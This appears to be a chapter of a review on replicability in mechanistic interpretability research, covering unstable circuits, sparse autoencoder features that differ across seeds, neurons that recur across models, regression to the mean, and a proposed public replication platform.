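Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and read the ten that most activated each of several neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs meant, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

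Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was the top ten for a neuron or direction or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the randomly selected sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the dataset, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. The annotators also differed, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

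The patterns arise because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be similar. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the top sentences from Quora have little in common with those from a set of novels. In 62 per cent of comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap. A researcher who uses only one collection may therefore be reading sentences that activate the neuron much less than others would.

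The team did find some stable meaning. They divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs. If the order of the groups were random, it would happen for about one pair in 13 million.

The team's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final state, which correspond to the residual stream, not to the neurons inside the MLP blocks. Features have no obvious reason to line up with those coordinates, so it is not very surprising that the coordinates did no better than random directions. The result is a strong reason to distrust labels based on one collection of texts, but it says little against MLP neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies, each of which predicts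 a particular next token, may not be subject to the illusion, because the top texts for each came from at least two parts of a varied collection.

### Unstable circuits

Automated searches for circuits also depend on the texts they use. A typical search estimates how much each connection between a model's components affects the answer, averages the estimates over many texts and keeps the strongest connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the resulting circuits vary, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters on the names task, verb agreement and a task that requires naming a year later than a given one.

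They generated 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset by drawing texts from it at random, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each sample. They also tried newly generated texts and paraphrased prompts. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Error is the share of texts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

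| What changed | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44 per cent |
| Newly generated texts | 0.79 | 30 per cent |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15 per cent |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 per cent of their connections, but 0.56 is still well below 0.8, which the team tentatively suggests as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new texts, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The team suggests that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. The rows aren't fully comparable, since nobody paraphrased the verb prompts.

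Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When the team measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across texts was often about half the mean. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many texts reduces this noise, but a small remaining error can still move a connection across the cutoff.

The settings of the search mattered even more. In one Llama model, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the task with years. The circuits shared only three connections, yet each one's answers differed from the model's on about a fifth of the texts.

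### Many circuits, one mechanism

A pair of circuits like this could reflect two mechanisms, or one mechanism that the search captured in two ways. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They used a copying task in which a model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The team divided the vocabulary into four bands from rare to common words, added a control that mixed the bands, and drew three sets of texts for each condition. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

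Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with averages of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model. Both are far above the overlap of about 0.014 expected between two random selections of that size. But only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. A researcher who compared diagrams could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

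To test what the differences did, the team added the connections found for only one band to those common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on texts from that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. On texts from another draw of the same band, circuits were 99 to 102 per cent as accurate as on their own draw. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

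These results would mean little if the test always found circuits interchangeable, so the team trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of the text indicating which to use. One rule was to copy a word from the text, and the other was to recall an answer memorized in training. In six of the networks, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test could therefore have detected separate mechanisms in the copying task, at least if they were as distinct as these.

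The team also swapped activations between bands, and the model's answer followed the swapped activation almost equally well within and between bands. This is weaker evidence, because in three of the five models the swap worked best at or next to the last layer. The answer is mostly determined by then, so a swap might work even between texts that the model had processed quite differently.

Repeating the experiment on verb agreement showed which results were specific to copying. The circuits again differed in structure and mostly worked across bands. In the copying task, rare words had also given larger circuits in all but the smallest model, and those circuits had worked better on common words than common-word circuits had on rare words, but neither pattern held for verbs.

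Méloux et al. and Makou et al. agree that a single search can't identify the circuit for a task, but they differ on whether the unstable circuits work. In every model but the smallest, the copying circuits retained at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. The bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 44 per cent of texts, so they can't all be versions of one working mechanism.

The search method probably explains much of this difference. Makou and colleagues mainly used a slower search that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect. When they tried a fast approximation like the one Méloux and colleagues used, circuits of the same size had 2 to 15 per cent accuracy in the four larger models. The circuit a search finds can therefore be unstable even when the computation is stable, but a researcher should first check that the circuit works and keep only the connections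 she selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points in these models.

### Autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder has its own random starting weights, so researchers can repeat the analysis with a new seed without retraining the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

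Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, while two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries trained for the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words.

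The researcher therefore can't treat one dictionary as a complete list of what a network represents. If it has no feature for sarcasm, a dictionary trained with another seed might. However, a cosine of 0.7 is a strict threshold for counting a feature as shared. In 768 dimensions, it is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for two random directions, and a feature whose partner has a cosine of 0.6 still counts as unshared.

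Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. But this figure is the average cosine similarity between paired features, not the share of features that match. The average could be 0.80 because every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or because a third of the pairs match perfectly and the rest fall just short of 0.7.

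The two papers conflict on which design is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable on artificial data with 16 known features, where the autoencoder had the right dictionary size and number of active features. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than an older design on real language models, where nobody knows the right value for either.

Dictionary size and the amount of training also affect whether features recur. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 per cent of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5 per cent in one of 32,768. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference but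 had only 2 per cent of the reference's features, and after 50 million it had 29 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder's features would recur.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and, for each feature in a given autoencoder, counted how many of the other 95 also contained it. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features appeared in nearly all of the autoencoders or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

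However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run. If four features lie at right angles to one another, another autoencoder can cover the same four dimensions with four directions that each have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every original feature. None of these directions would count as a match. In such cases, the network determines the region, but the autoencoder's choice of directions within it varies by chance from run to run.

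### What recurs across models

Retraining the language model is a harder test. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with different seeds. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other models, using activations on 100 million tokens. Such a large search produces some matches by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons from each match's correlation.

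Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized model, about 1.3 per cent, met the team's criterion for recurring, which was an average excess of more than 0.5. In a small model, 4.2 per cent did. The team had expected recurring neurons to be more likely to have a single meaning, and the ones it found usually had clear interpretations. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that over 80 per cent of such neurons still met the criterion at the next stages of training, and that ablating them significantly increased the loss.

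These percentages don't contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neurons are understandable, because a neuron can be understandable without having a counterpart in another network. Two networks might divide the same information among their neurons differently. If they also differ by a rotation, as McCann suspects, comparing neurons one by one would miss most of the similarity. He predicts that once researchers correct for the rotation, tools based on activations will transfer between networks better than tools based on weights.

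Similarity is easier to find at a coarser level. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the large-scale organisation of a small model recurred across four seeds, though it examines three of them less closely and does not identify what caused the remaining differences. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that networks trained on different tasks, and even on images and text, develop similar representations, which become more similar as size and performance increase. Researchers who predict that a finding will recur should therefore specify whether it concerns a neuron, a direction, a region or an overall pattern.

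### Why striking results shrink

Even a real effect usually looks smaller the second time if researchers chose it for being large. Suppose the researcher ablates 1,000 neurons one at a time and measures how far the network's accuracy on cats falls. The true effects average 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1. Her limited set of photographs adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a neuron's true effect is

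average + [true variance / (true variance + error variance)] × (measured effect − average)

The fraction here is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The largest of the 1,000 measured effects will typically be about 6.6 points, which is 4.6 above the average. Its true size is probably about 2 + 4.6/2 = 4.3 points, so she should expect about that much on new photographs. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The neuron reached the top of her list partly because its true effect is large and partly because error raised the measurement, and that error won't recur on new photographs.

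Correcting for multiple comparisons helps her decide whether there is any effect, but the measured effect of a neuron that passes will still tend to be too large. Using four times as many photographs would halve the standard deviation of the error. The fraction would rise to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the largest measured effect would typically be 5.6 points, with a true size of about 4.9.

The same arithmetic applies to the strongest connection in a circuit or the best description of a feature. It also partly explains why published effects in psychology so often shrink or disappear when others repeat the studies. If 6.6 points astonished her, she should ask whether 4.3 would have too.

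### A standing audit

Researchers often learn from a forum post, a chat server or a private message that a result failed to replicate. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms at any time, and link them to the original work. They would also debate guidelines on editable pages, such as a requirement to run a method on random networks.

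The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, everyone following a claim that relied on it would get a warning. For example, Hase and colleagues found that successfully editing a fact in a model doesn't confirm where the model stores it. The platform could then have flagged earlier papers that assumed it does. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these dependencies and rerun code, with people checking the results.

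Replication mainly takes skilled labour, and checking a small part of somebody else's paper earns less prestige than publishing a new one. Lan and colleagues hope that a platform with public portfolios of reviews and replications would change this, but they haven't yet recruited the users it needs to be useful. Replication can also take a lot of computing time. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract their circuits from models far smaller than today's best.

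A study that satisfies a checklist may also look more rigorous than it is, and early standards could discourage unusual methods. Lan and colleagues therefore want minimal guidelines that nobody treats as proof of correctness. They leave open who would govern the system, how anyone would enforce its rules and how it would work for the largest models. The record of failed replications seems worth building first, because it needs no agreement on standards.

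### When a failed repetition is informative

A failure to repeat counts against a finding only to the extent that a true finding would have repeated. Suppose a feature the network really uses has a 60 per cent chance of appearing in a second autoencoder, and an artefact has a 10 per cent chance. If the feature fails to appear, the odds that it is an artefact are multiplied by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Five independent failures would multiply the odds by about 58.

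However, the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the failures wouldn't be independent. Suppose six in ten real features appear in every run and the rest in none, while one in ten artefacts appears in every run and the rest in none. Then failing to find the feature in five runs is no more informative than failing to find it in one. The researcher would learn more by ablating the feature, or by checking whether other dictionaries cover the same region with different directions.

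A failed replication is most useful when the researcher knows what changed between the two attempts. Finding the pizza algorithm showed that whether a network learns the clock algorithm depends on how strongly it can use attention, which is more informative than finding another clock would have been. If only the seed changed, the failure shows that the architecture and the data don't determine the result, which is strong evidence against any theory that they do.

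Some claims don't need to hold for other networks. If a company wants to know why its chatbot gives dangerous advice, a circuit that exists only in that chatbot may be the explanation it needs. The researcher should repeat the test on new conversations with the same model. She would learn very little from retraining the model with another seed.
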